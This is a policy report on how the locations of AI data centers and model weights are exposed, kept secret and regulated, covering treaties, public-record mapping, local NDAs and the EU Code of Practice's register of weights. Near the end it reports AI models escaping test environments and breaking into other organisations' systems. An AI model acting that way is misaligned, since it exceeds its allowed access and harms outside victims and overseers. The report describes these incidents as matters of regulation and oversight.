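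Additional Protocol I, the first of two treaties added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, sets a rule for cases where it is unclear whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is helping the military: "it shall be presumed not to be used so". Under that rule, secrecy about a data center's contents should protect it, since secrecy creates doubt. But Mayhew (2025), in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, shows that Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, though the general duty to spare civilians still binds them.

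An announcement would also be hard to believe, because outsiders can't inspect a cloud company's servers and the company could bring in military work the next day without changing the building. If some buildings did carry a credible civilian label, the ones without it would stand out. A label would be more useful if governments kept military computing in separate buildings. Those buildings would become clear targets, and the rest would have a better claim to protection. The Pentagon has instead been moving toward running its networks on the same commercial clouds that serve banks and taxi apps.

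Governments have a separate reason to want this information, whether or not it is made public. According to RUSI, most states do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which cloud buildings, and they should treat this as a strategic priority. A country with a limited number of air-defense missiles has to decide which buildings to defend, and it can't choose well without knowing what each one supports. Confidential reports of each site and the services that depend on it would meet this need. Adding model names would help only if losing a particular model would itself be an emergency.

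### Lists of places not to attack

India and Pakistan have tried to protect their nuclear installations by disclosing the locations to each other. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, signed on December 31, 1988, bars each country from destroying or damaging the other's installations, directly or indirectly, or helping anyone else do so. Every January 1, the two countries exchange lists of the sites covered, with coordinates. The lists don't distinguish between civilian and military sites.

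India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992. On January 1, 2026, officials handed them over simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026) notes that this happened even though the two countries had fought for four days the previous May and relations were still frozen. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study written before that fighting and based on declassified documents and interviews, found that both sides had consistently complied in peace and in conflict.

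This disclosure goes to a hostile neighbor with nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone can tell it has done no harm. Its benefit is less clear, because neither country may ever have wanted to bomb the other's reactors. General rules have a worse record than this bilateral agreement. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Additional Protocol I, which gives nuclear power plants special protection, yet drones damaged a reactor's containment structure at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in April 2024.

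Similar lists would protect data centers only if each side had something it wanted the other to spare. India and Pakistan both own nuclear sites, and fallout from a damaged reactor could drift back over the attacker's own territory. A damaged data center releases no radiation, so the attacker has less to fear. Iran also has no cloud campuses on the American scale to offer in exchange. But Iran has repeatedly linked Gulf data centers to its own power plants, desalination plants and nuclear sites in its threats, which suggests that a bargain with the United States might have to put all of these on the same list.

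The promise would also have to hold regardless of what a data center contained. The India–Pakistan lists avoid arguments about use by covering military sites too. A treaty that protected only civilian data centers would reopen those arguments, and a data center's contents can change overnight. But a treaty that protected every listed building would let armies hide their computing in them, and Iran would be unlikely to agree to spare servers that help choose targets in Iran. Even the special protection for nuclear power plants in Additional Protocol I ends if a plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Lawyers could write a similar exception for data centers, but proving that a server hall gives "direct support" would be much harder than tracing a power line from a nuclear plant.

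Each South Asian government controls the sites on its own list. The data centers damaged in March were in the UAE and Bahrain, belonged to an American company and served customers from many places, and Iran attacked them because of a war with the United States and Israel. A similar agreement covering them would need the consent of at least the attacker, the host state and the owner's government, and the cloud company would have to supply accurate information. The host state could not make promises about how its tenants used the machines unless it had the power to inspect them.

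If all of that could be arranged, the list would be fairly easy to draw up. It could name sites without saying which models they hold, so it would reveal little that satellites and planning records don't already show and would be of little help to a thief. It would need only occasional updating. Governments could exchange it privately, as they do the nuclear lists, to avoid giving it to people who have signed no treaty. But a government with a secret site would have to choose between revealing it and leaving it outside the other side's promise.

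### Individual attackers

Treaties do not restrain individuals who act alone. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, after an undercover employee gave him what he thought were explosives. Federal prosecutors described a handwritten list of data center addresses. They said he hoped to knock out much of the internet and believed the servers he had chosen were used by the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies. He pleaded guilty that June and was sentenced in October to ten years in prison.

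Pendley needed very little information to choose a target. An amateur could get a list of addresses, and he guessed what the buildings held from his own beliefs about whom Amazon served. Secrecy about the contents did not deter him, and he would have chosen the same target if those beliefs had been wrong. The case began when a member of the public told the FBI about his posts on a militia forum, and it ended because the supplier he trusted worked for the government. Keeping the addresses off official websites would probably have delayed him by only a few hours.

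His case also shows where a public record linking models to sites might make things worse. Someone with a grudge against one AI company can't easily act on it if the company rents halls in a dozen unmarked buildings, and the record would tell that person which building to go to. The record wouldn't help someone with a grievance against the whole industry, who could target any large data center.

Grievances against data centers became easier to find in 2026. Seven out of ten Americans oppose an AI data center near their homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Residents complain about electricity prices, water use and constant noise. Some of the anger has turned violent. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers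 Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

People who study crime prevention have long worried that guarding one target sends attackers to another, and the shooting fits that concern. A data center typically has high fences, controlled entrances and cameras designed to protect against intruders on the ground, while a council member's house usually has little protection. Much of a data center's power supply is also exposed because it lies outside the fence, and attacks on electrical substations in the United States go back well before the AI boom. By this argument, money spent on guarding server halls protects the weights and the equipment but may shift some of the danger to people and places that can't afford guards.

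One shooting can't establish that, because the gunman may never have thought about attacking a building, and the project, still waiting for approval, may not have had one. But the shooting does show a limit to what secrecy could achieve. The gunman targeted the official for taking a public position, which no rule about where companies keep their models would have hidden. Secrecy could even make officials more exposed if a company stays anonymous behind a development firm and residents know only the names of the officials who voted for the project.

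Federal agencies and state and local police have been assessing "anti-tech extremism", according to leaked documents first reported by Wired and described by Tom's Hardware. A New York intelligence office warned that disruption from AI over the next five years could fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and violent extremism. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania, where police and federal agencies share intelligence, listed state-sponsored groups, criminals and environmental extremists among those who might target US data centers. These assessments are unsurprising after the Gulf strikes and the Indianapolis shooting.

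The objection is that the documents appear to put people with different ideologies, people with ordinary worries and even online trolls into one category. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a US civil-rights organization, told Wired that agencies have long treated protest, or just strong opinions, as a sign of coming violence. Reynolds called suspicious activity reports, the tips that feed such bulletins, "incredibly unreliable" because the standards for filing them are loose and officers can read their own biases into vague or innocent behavior. Other experts noted that some of the activity listed as suspicious could be peaceful protest.

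This matters for disclosure because a resident preparing for a planning hearing and someone planning an attack would both want to know where the data center will be, who will use it, how much power it will draw and where the power lines will run. If officials treat this information as secret, they will tend to treat the people asking for it as suspects, though far more of them are residents than attackers. In the 2021 case, the useful tip was about what a man said he wanted to do. Looking for people interested in data center locations would have flagged many who were only concerned about noise.

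## Finding AI data centers from public records

Residents and attackers can usually find a large AI data center without asking its owner. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes a free online map of the biggest ones, with their owners, estimated power use and satellite images of their construction. The map, called the Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched with 13 US sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, it now covers 96 sites, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

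### From a news story to an estimate of computing power

Epoch AI's researchers start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. A search for one site sometimes turns up another. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, the researchers came across buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch's *Methodology*.

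The researchers often start with only the name of a county. They then look through free satellite images for large patches of newly cleared land, and buy sharper images of anything promising. They knew from press reports that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognized the buildings there because the site looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. From above, a big AI data center differs from a warehouse mainly in its outdoor cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby.

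Local permit records supply much of the remaining information. US operators normally need an air-quality permit because backup generators usually burn diesel, and many local governments put the applications online. An application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Contractors, grid operators and executives also reveal details. Epoch has used a contractor's description of its work for Meta, and Elon Musk's posts about the data centers of his AI company, xAI.

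The last step is to estimate what is inside. Servers turn their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a clue to how much power the computers use. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. They then work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. Suppose, to invent an example, that the computers in a building can draw 100 megawatts and that the likely chip uses 1,000 watts. Epoch typically multiplies the chip's own draw by about 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network:

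100,000,000 watts ÷ (1,000 watts × 1.74) ≈ 57,500 chips.

### How accurate and complete the map is

Epoch's method works well where someone can check it. At a Google building in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch had only another estimate to compare with, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Epoch adjusted it using the same data. Epoch expects a typical power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so a building listed at 100 megawatts could easily be 75 or 135 megawatts.

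Misidentified equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

Epoch estimated that on December 3, 2026 the hub covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent), up from about 15 percent at launch. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, nearly all opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch says it can easily miss sites under 100 megawatts, so the hub is probably less complete for sites that are older, smaller or outside the United States. A copy of a model that answers users needs only a small group of chips, so many of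 these copies are probably in buildings the hub doesn't list.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a case study from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organization, is more cautious about what satellite images alone can show. Its author had worked on Epoch's hub, so it is not a fully independent check. The study found that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown sites, because many large buildings look alike. They are also poor for monitoring a finished data center, where little changes outside except the cars. Satellites can't photograph chips through a roof, but an image taken before the roof goes on may show the foundations, from which an analyst could estimate how many rows of servers will fit.

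Images can also help check a company's claims about a site. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced that the steel structures for its new building in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only around August. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data center that had been offered permits for 15, according to the Federation. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The data center's location was never secret, and residents benefited from being able to examine the site closely.

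### What the cloud companies publish

Google publishes a directory of its data centers, but Amazon is much less open. According to Yglesias (2026), in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, everyone in the business knows that Amazon's largest cluster of buildings on the US East Coast is in Northern Virginia, but the company withholds exact addresses for security reasons and won't say which facilities it uses.

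Amazon's policy has done little to hide its biggest site, a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. It is the largest data center in Epoch's hub, measured by the power available to its computers, and Epoch's name for it includes Anthropic's. The policy probably works better in Northern Virginia, where similar buildings stand close together and an outsider can't easily tell whose is whose. Yglesias points to two NTT data centers there with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them. Even counting the buildings is difficult, partly because "data center" is not really a category in federal regulation. Pew and the Manhattan Institute have published charts showing different leads for Virginia over Texas, one based on the number of data centers and the other on their power capacity.

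In October 2018 WikiLeaks published "Amazon Atlas", a leaked internal Amazon list from late 2015 with the addresses of more than 100 data centers in 15 cities and nine countries. Many were colocation sites. At one of them, according to the document, Amazon used the name "Vandalay Industries", a fake company from the television comedy *Seinfeld*, on badges and in letters to the building's manager.

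The list was almost three years old when it came out, but much of it was probably still correct because buildings stay in place. Amazon had no practical way to replace a hundred addresses, though it could have replaced a stolen password in minutes. There is no widely known case of the list helping someone attack a building. It identified Amazon's buildings but not which customer's files were in each.

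Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish tables of the AI models that customers can use in each cloud region, which give a rough guide to where copies of the models run. Anyone can look up whether Claude is available in Frankfurt or Tokyo, for example. But a model may be listed in a region even though the weights that answer customers there are in another country, because all three companies also sell versions of the service that send requests to whichever region has spare capacity. The tables also leave out training clusters and archives, which can also hold weights.

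### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Much of the secrecy around new data centers comes from nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which local officials promise a developer not to reveal its plans. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with a data center built, approved or proposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*.

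Developers usually approach a town while they are still comparing sites, and they don't want rival towns to learn which properties they are considering. They also want to keep the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans private, according to Saxena (2026), *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*. Microsoft has also cited "early security considerations". Some officials defend nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) too. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told NPR that companies share more with the state when they know it will stay private, and that without NDAs the work "just doesn't happen".

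Residents object that they hear about a project only after officials have negotiated the tax breaks, water and power. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that five elected officials in different counties said nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) stopped them from informing their constituents. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reports that a journalist in Georgia obtained a development agreement with a local water authority with even the company's name blacked out. There is some evidence that towns can manage without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana won a data center without signing one, and its president, Kenny Havard, thinks they make sense only when a company shares proprietary information. Stacie McDonald, who advises developers on dealing with residents, doubts that NDAs work, since construction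 workers "tell the whole town".

By the autumn of 2026, NDAs with local governments had become a political problem, and several companies had given them up. Microsoft was the first, promising in March to stop using them and to end existing ones worldwide. But Microsoft's *Putting communities first* says the company will still ask officials to keep building designs and security controls out of public records where the law allows. GeekWire reports that Microsoft will also keep using NDAs when it buys land privately, and that it had recently helped defeat a Washington state bill that would have required data centers to disclose more.

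Amazon followed on October 2 with a policy against NDAs with local governments. The policy covers only future agreements, and Amazon did not answer when Wired asked about contractors who negotiate on its behalf, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026). The question matters because an official in Wharton County, Texas, had signed an NDA with a consulting firm working on an Amazon project, not with Amazon. Google has said it has also stopped requiring NDAs, and Meta is reviewing its use of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026).

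On November 5, two days after voters in several states elected candidates who favored limits on data centers, OpenAI pledged to avoid NDAs in data center deals (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). It kept a narrow exception for confidential business information, and one of its Wisconsin projects is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency, according to Saxena.

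All of these are voluntary policies that the companies could reverse. A few governments have tried firmer rules. Pima County, Arizona, now requires every NDA to expire, and officials to release all the details, 90 days before a public body votes on a project, according to the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group. The institute also lists bills to ban the agreements in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois, none of which had passed when it wrote. Courts can also order disclosure afterwards. A judge ordered Frederick County, Maryland, to hand over its correspondence with Amazon about a data center that residents had already blocked, according to Boondoggle's *REVEALED*.

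None of the pledges mentions which AI models a data center will run, and residents have mostly asked about things such as water, noise and electricity bills. The name of a future tenant comes closest to revealing where weights are stored, at least where one AI company rents the whole building. Microsoft's exception for security controls is easier to defend on security grounds, since it resembles RAND's advice to keep the details of a site's protection secret even when everyone knows the address.

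### What Europe collects and keeps confidential

The European Union asks for more information about each data center than any US federal agency does, but it publishes less about individual sites than many US counties do. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators must report every year on data centers whose computing equipment has at least 500 kilowatts of installed power. Reports include each site's name, owner and municipality, and figures such as its energy and water use. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

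A 2024 regulation under the directive set up a European database for these reports. It requires the European Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual sites confidential, while the public sees totals for each country and for the EU. This is somewhat at odds with the directive, which expected operators to publish much of the same information themselves, apart from trade secrets.

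The scheme suits an energy ministry planning its grid, but someone who lives beside a data center can't use it to look up the building's water use. In either form, it poses almost no risk to the security of model weights. An annual report of a building's energy use doesn't list the models inside, and an attacker could learn the municipality from a local newspaper. The rule mainly protects commercial information.

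### What is still hard to find out

Small sites are the easiest to keep secret. They may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building, with nothing distinctive on the roof, and often no journalist has written about them. A room in such a building that held a few archived copies of a developer's weights would be much harder to find than a campus that uses as much power as a city.

Which models are at which site is also mostly secret. Epoch's researchers say that even after a perfect analysis of a building they may not know who uses it, because AI companies rent from cloud companies and the arrangement for a given data center is "often secret". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, published just after the launch, quoted the same passage with "sometimes" instead of "often". Campuses built for one AI company, like the Indiana site, are exceptions, but even there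 an outsider can't tell whether the machines are training a new model or answering users.

Logical location does not appear in any of these sources, since permits and photographs contain nothing about accounts, machine names or file paths.

### Whether collecting public facts adds risk

A collection of public facts may be more dangerous than any of the facts alone. US intelligence officials call this the mosaic theory. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not.

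An early dispute of this kind involved Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, who used public sources to map the fiber-optic cables of the United States and the businesses that depended on them. In 2003 the Washington Post reported that his work had alarmed officials. Richard Clarke, who had recently stepped down as White House cybersecurity adviser, said Gorman should hand in his dissertation, get a grade and then burn it.

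The security case against Epoch's map is fairly weak. A government can buy satellite images or take its own, and Iran had footage of the Abu Dhabi campus for its threat video. The map would save an amateur some time, but Seth Pendley, who planned to bomb an Amazon data center in 2021, had a list of addresses more than four years before the map existed. The map is also useful. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media that insiders have plenty of proprietary data and most other people have none, so a public source seemed worthwhile.

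The order's test is more useful for judging what someone could work out by combining sources. Suppose a cloud company's table lists a model in a region where the company has three data centers, and permits and satellite images show that only one of them has the power and cooling for AI. A reader could then guess which building holds the weights, even though nobody has published the link between the model and the building. Routing between regions would make the guess less reliable, and the guess would be nearly useless in a region with thirty suitable buildings. Even without model names, a regulator's published list of AI sites could therefore reveal the link for a developer with only one or two sites in a country.

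Scattering information about a data center across separate records is becoming a poor defense. Permits in hundreds of county databases used to be tedious to search, which gave some protection to the buildings they describe. Epoch's researchers now often use AI tools to find and search these databases, and anyone else can use the same tools.

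## The European Code of Practice and its internal register of weights

The EU's code of practice commits the developers that sign it to record which machines hold their models' weights and where those machines are. Outsiders can't get this information from permits and satellite images. Developers keep the record private, and although a regulator can probably demand to see it, the public can't.

### Who signs the Code

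The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on July 10, 2025.

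Signing the Code is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with weights. Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so, under the article that activeMind.legal reproduces. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

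Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What the Code requires for weights

Under the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defenses should stop. The Code doesn't set a required security level, though it mentions RAND's report on securing weights as useful guidance. An appendix then lists measures, and Appendix 4.2 covers "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights. "Unreleased" seems to mean that the public can't download them, because the duty to protect them lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. A model sold only through an API would therefore count as unreleased.

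The first item in Appendix 4.2 is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". Its purpose is accountability for every copy. The Code has no template for the register and no rule on how often to update it.

The wording is ambiguous in at least two ways. "Locations" could mean buildings or the accounts and file paths where the weights sit. A developer that rents its servers would need the cloud company's help to list street addresses. "Stored" is unclear because the same appendix elsewhere treats stored weights and weights in use separately, so a developer could argue that the register has to list only the copies on disk. That would make the register shorter and easier to keep accurate, but it would leave out the servers that answer users, which are most of the machines a thief could attack.

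Under the other measures in Appendix 4.2, developers control access to every device that stores weights and receive an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. They encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, they use confidential computing. They allow only people who need to be there into the data centers, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people or devices.

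The alerts and the inspections both depend on the register. An alert about an "unmanaged" device is only as reliable as the list of managed ones, and a company won't know to inspect a site if it has forgotten that the site holds a copy of the weights.

Signatories can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose, but they must justify doing so to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. A company could therefore do without a register if it had another way of accounting for every copy, though it's hard to think of one that wouldn't amount to a list of them.

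A model is also exempt from all the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free alternative. But openly available models keep improving, so closed models become exempt as they age. An archived model as old as Claude Opus 3 is probably exempt already. Other reasons for knowing where old weights are, such as the personal data they may contain, still apply.

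### After a theft or a deletion order

Suppose a developer finds one of its models on a file-sharing site, and the files match the second of several versions it trained. A good register shows which machines ever held that version, so investigators can start with thirty servers instead of ten thousand. They can then check who had access to those servers, replace the encryption keys and look for signs of tampering. If the register also lists copies that the developer gave to partners, it would help with leaks like the one from an early Mistral customer in 2024. The register can't list the thief's copy or help get the weights back.

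A deletion order requires the developer to find every copy, not just the one that leaked. If a court orders a company to destroy a model that exists as 6 training checkpoints, 2 archives and 300 serving copies, a complete register lets the company turn the order into a list of 308 deletions, each with a date and the name of whoever carried it out. Without one, the company can only declare that it has deleted every copy it could find, and a researcher's forgotten copy would survive. The Code's rule about when protection ends has the same weakness, since a developer can't be sure it has securely deleted a model unless it knows where all the copies were.

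The register is useful because it records where copies of the weights are stored, but this also makes it a tempting target. An intruder who reads it learns the copies' logical locations and perhaps which buildings hold them. The Code requires the register to be "secure" but doesn't explain what that involves. A developer could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the file paths in one system and the building addresses in another.

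### Who may see what

| Who | What they can get | Would it reveal where the weights are? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | The register | Yes |
| An outside security reviewer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Possibly |
| The AI Office, for every model | A report on the model's risks and the measures against them | Probably not in detail |
| The AI Office, on request | Further information it needs to check compliance | Yes, if it asks for the register |
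| The AI Office, after a theft | An incident report within five days | Perhaps in part |
| The public | Summaries with sensitive parts removed | No |

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes all the security measures, and the only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. The Office would therefore normally learn that a register exists but would not see its entries. The national security exception could matter if the United States classified the locations of its most advanced models, because an American developer would then have a reason to withhold those locations from the Office.

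The AI Office could probably demand the register. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request any documentation a developer has drawn up under the relevant parts of the Act, plus "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. The register is direct evidence of whether the developer protects its weights. The Code's list of documents to keep ready for the Office does not mention the register, but signatories must also keep track of their security measures to prove they follow the Code. Developers can be fined for refusing a request or for supplying false or incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

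A developer's best argument against handing over the register would be that the Office doesn't need all of it. Article 78 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. An official could read the register on the developer's premises, or pick fifty entries and ask for proof of them. Either method would show whether the register is accurate without creating another copy in Brussels.

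Article 78 also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and public and national security, put cybersecurity measures in place, and delete data once they no longer need it. That would rule out publishing the locations. But the article allows authorities to share information with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a list that a developer gave to the AI Office could in principle lawfully reach another state. The list could also be stolen. If the Office held complete registers from ten developers, a hacker could learn where the world's most valuable models are stored, so it would be safer for the Office to inspect the registers without keeping them.

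The Office can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it receives is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, under *Article 92* of the AI Act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 10, 2026, access for these evaluations may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

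The last power is in tension with the Code, whose registers and copying alerts work because every access leaves a trace. Security teams are trained to worry about access that leaves none, as an evaluator's would under this power. The experts must keep proper security arrangements of their own, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. Still, an obvious compromise would be to hide the evaluators' questions from the developer but keep logging any attempt to copy the weights.

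A narrower route for leaks opens if the Commission brings a formal case. After it sends a company preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file under strict terms. Most of the file would concern the company itself, but it could also contain documents from a rival or a cloud provider. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to whoever supplied it outweighs the accused company's need to see it, and a list of where another developer's weights are stored would be a strong candidate for withholding.

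Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. A fuller analysis of the cause follows, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's end. These items don't include where the weights were stored, though it would be difficult to explain a theft without naming the system the weights came from. A developer would have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service under this rule, but probably not under California's SB 53, which requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

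The public gets the least information. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. A reader might learn that a company keeps a register of weights, but not what is in it.

### What California and New York require companies to publish

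The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the public a little more. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to follow the frameworks they publish, including their commitments on the security of unreleased weights. It also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they do so. A company that falsely announced it kept a register of every copy could therefore face a civil penalty from the state's attorney general. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, though, so a company can avoid this risk by promising less.

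Under the Californian law, a company that redacts its framework must describe the "character and justification" of what it has removed. It might write that it cut two paragraphs about storage arrangements to protect its cybersecurity. The description can be vaguer if detail would give away the secret, and the company must keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can't tell whether the cut was necessary, but an investigator could later compare the two versions. The Code allows similar removals without requiring companies to explain them, so a reader of a European summary may not know that anything is missing. Europe could copy this part of the Californian law at almost no risk to security.

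New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred New York's bill to California's law because the bill would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, giving the public some recourse against those that didn't. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy, but let the attorney general see a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so a developer can probably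 publish much the same redacted document in both states.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

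The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to some of the leading developers, which the Commission did not name. According to Nemko Digital, it covered their cybersecurity, their physical safeguards, and their measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. These questions are closely related to the register, but the Commission has not published them, so it isn't known whether any were about where the weights are stored.

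The better-known cases concern break-ins by AI models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during security tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Officials confirmed that both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

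In October the Commission asked both companies for details, and it received their answers on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both as early as December, though it may wait until January. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

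Nobody has reported that weights left either company in these incidents. The models attacked other people's systems over the internet, and knowing which building they were running in would have done little to help the victims or investigators. The cases matter to the register because they have started a legal dispute. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

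If that is right, the Code and the Act differ on unreleased models, whose weights a thief would want most. Signatories promise to protect a model from development onward, so their registers should list it long before its release. But the Commission may have little power to check those entries until the model goes on sale or something goes wrong. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court may eventually have to decide, which would affect how much of a register the AI Office can demand.

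### Whether anyone can check a secret register

Outsiders can't tell whether a register they never see is complete, or whether it exists. A company can sign the Code, describe its register in a report and let the list go out of date. Publishing the register would let people check only the buildings it lists. A journalist outside a data center can't tell whether the servers inside match the entries, so publication would expose the public to the security risk while allowing little verification.

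Auditors can do much better because they can go inside. They would have to test the list in two ways: by choosing entries and confirming that the copies are where the register puts them, and by choosing machines and confirming that any weights on them are in the register. Only the second test finds forgotten copies, and it works even if the auditor examines a small share of the machines. Suppose 10,000 servers include 50 with unlisted copies, or 0.5 percent. The chance that a random check of 600 servers misses all of them is about:

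0.995^600 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

So the auditor has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking 200 servers would lower this to about 63 percent. But the calculation assumes the auditor has a full list of the company's machines to sample from. The auditor would miss a copy on an employee's laptop at home, or on a server the company has left off its inventory.
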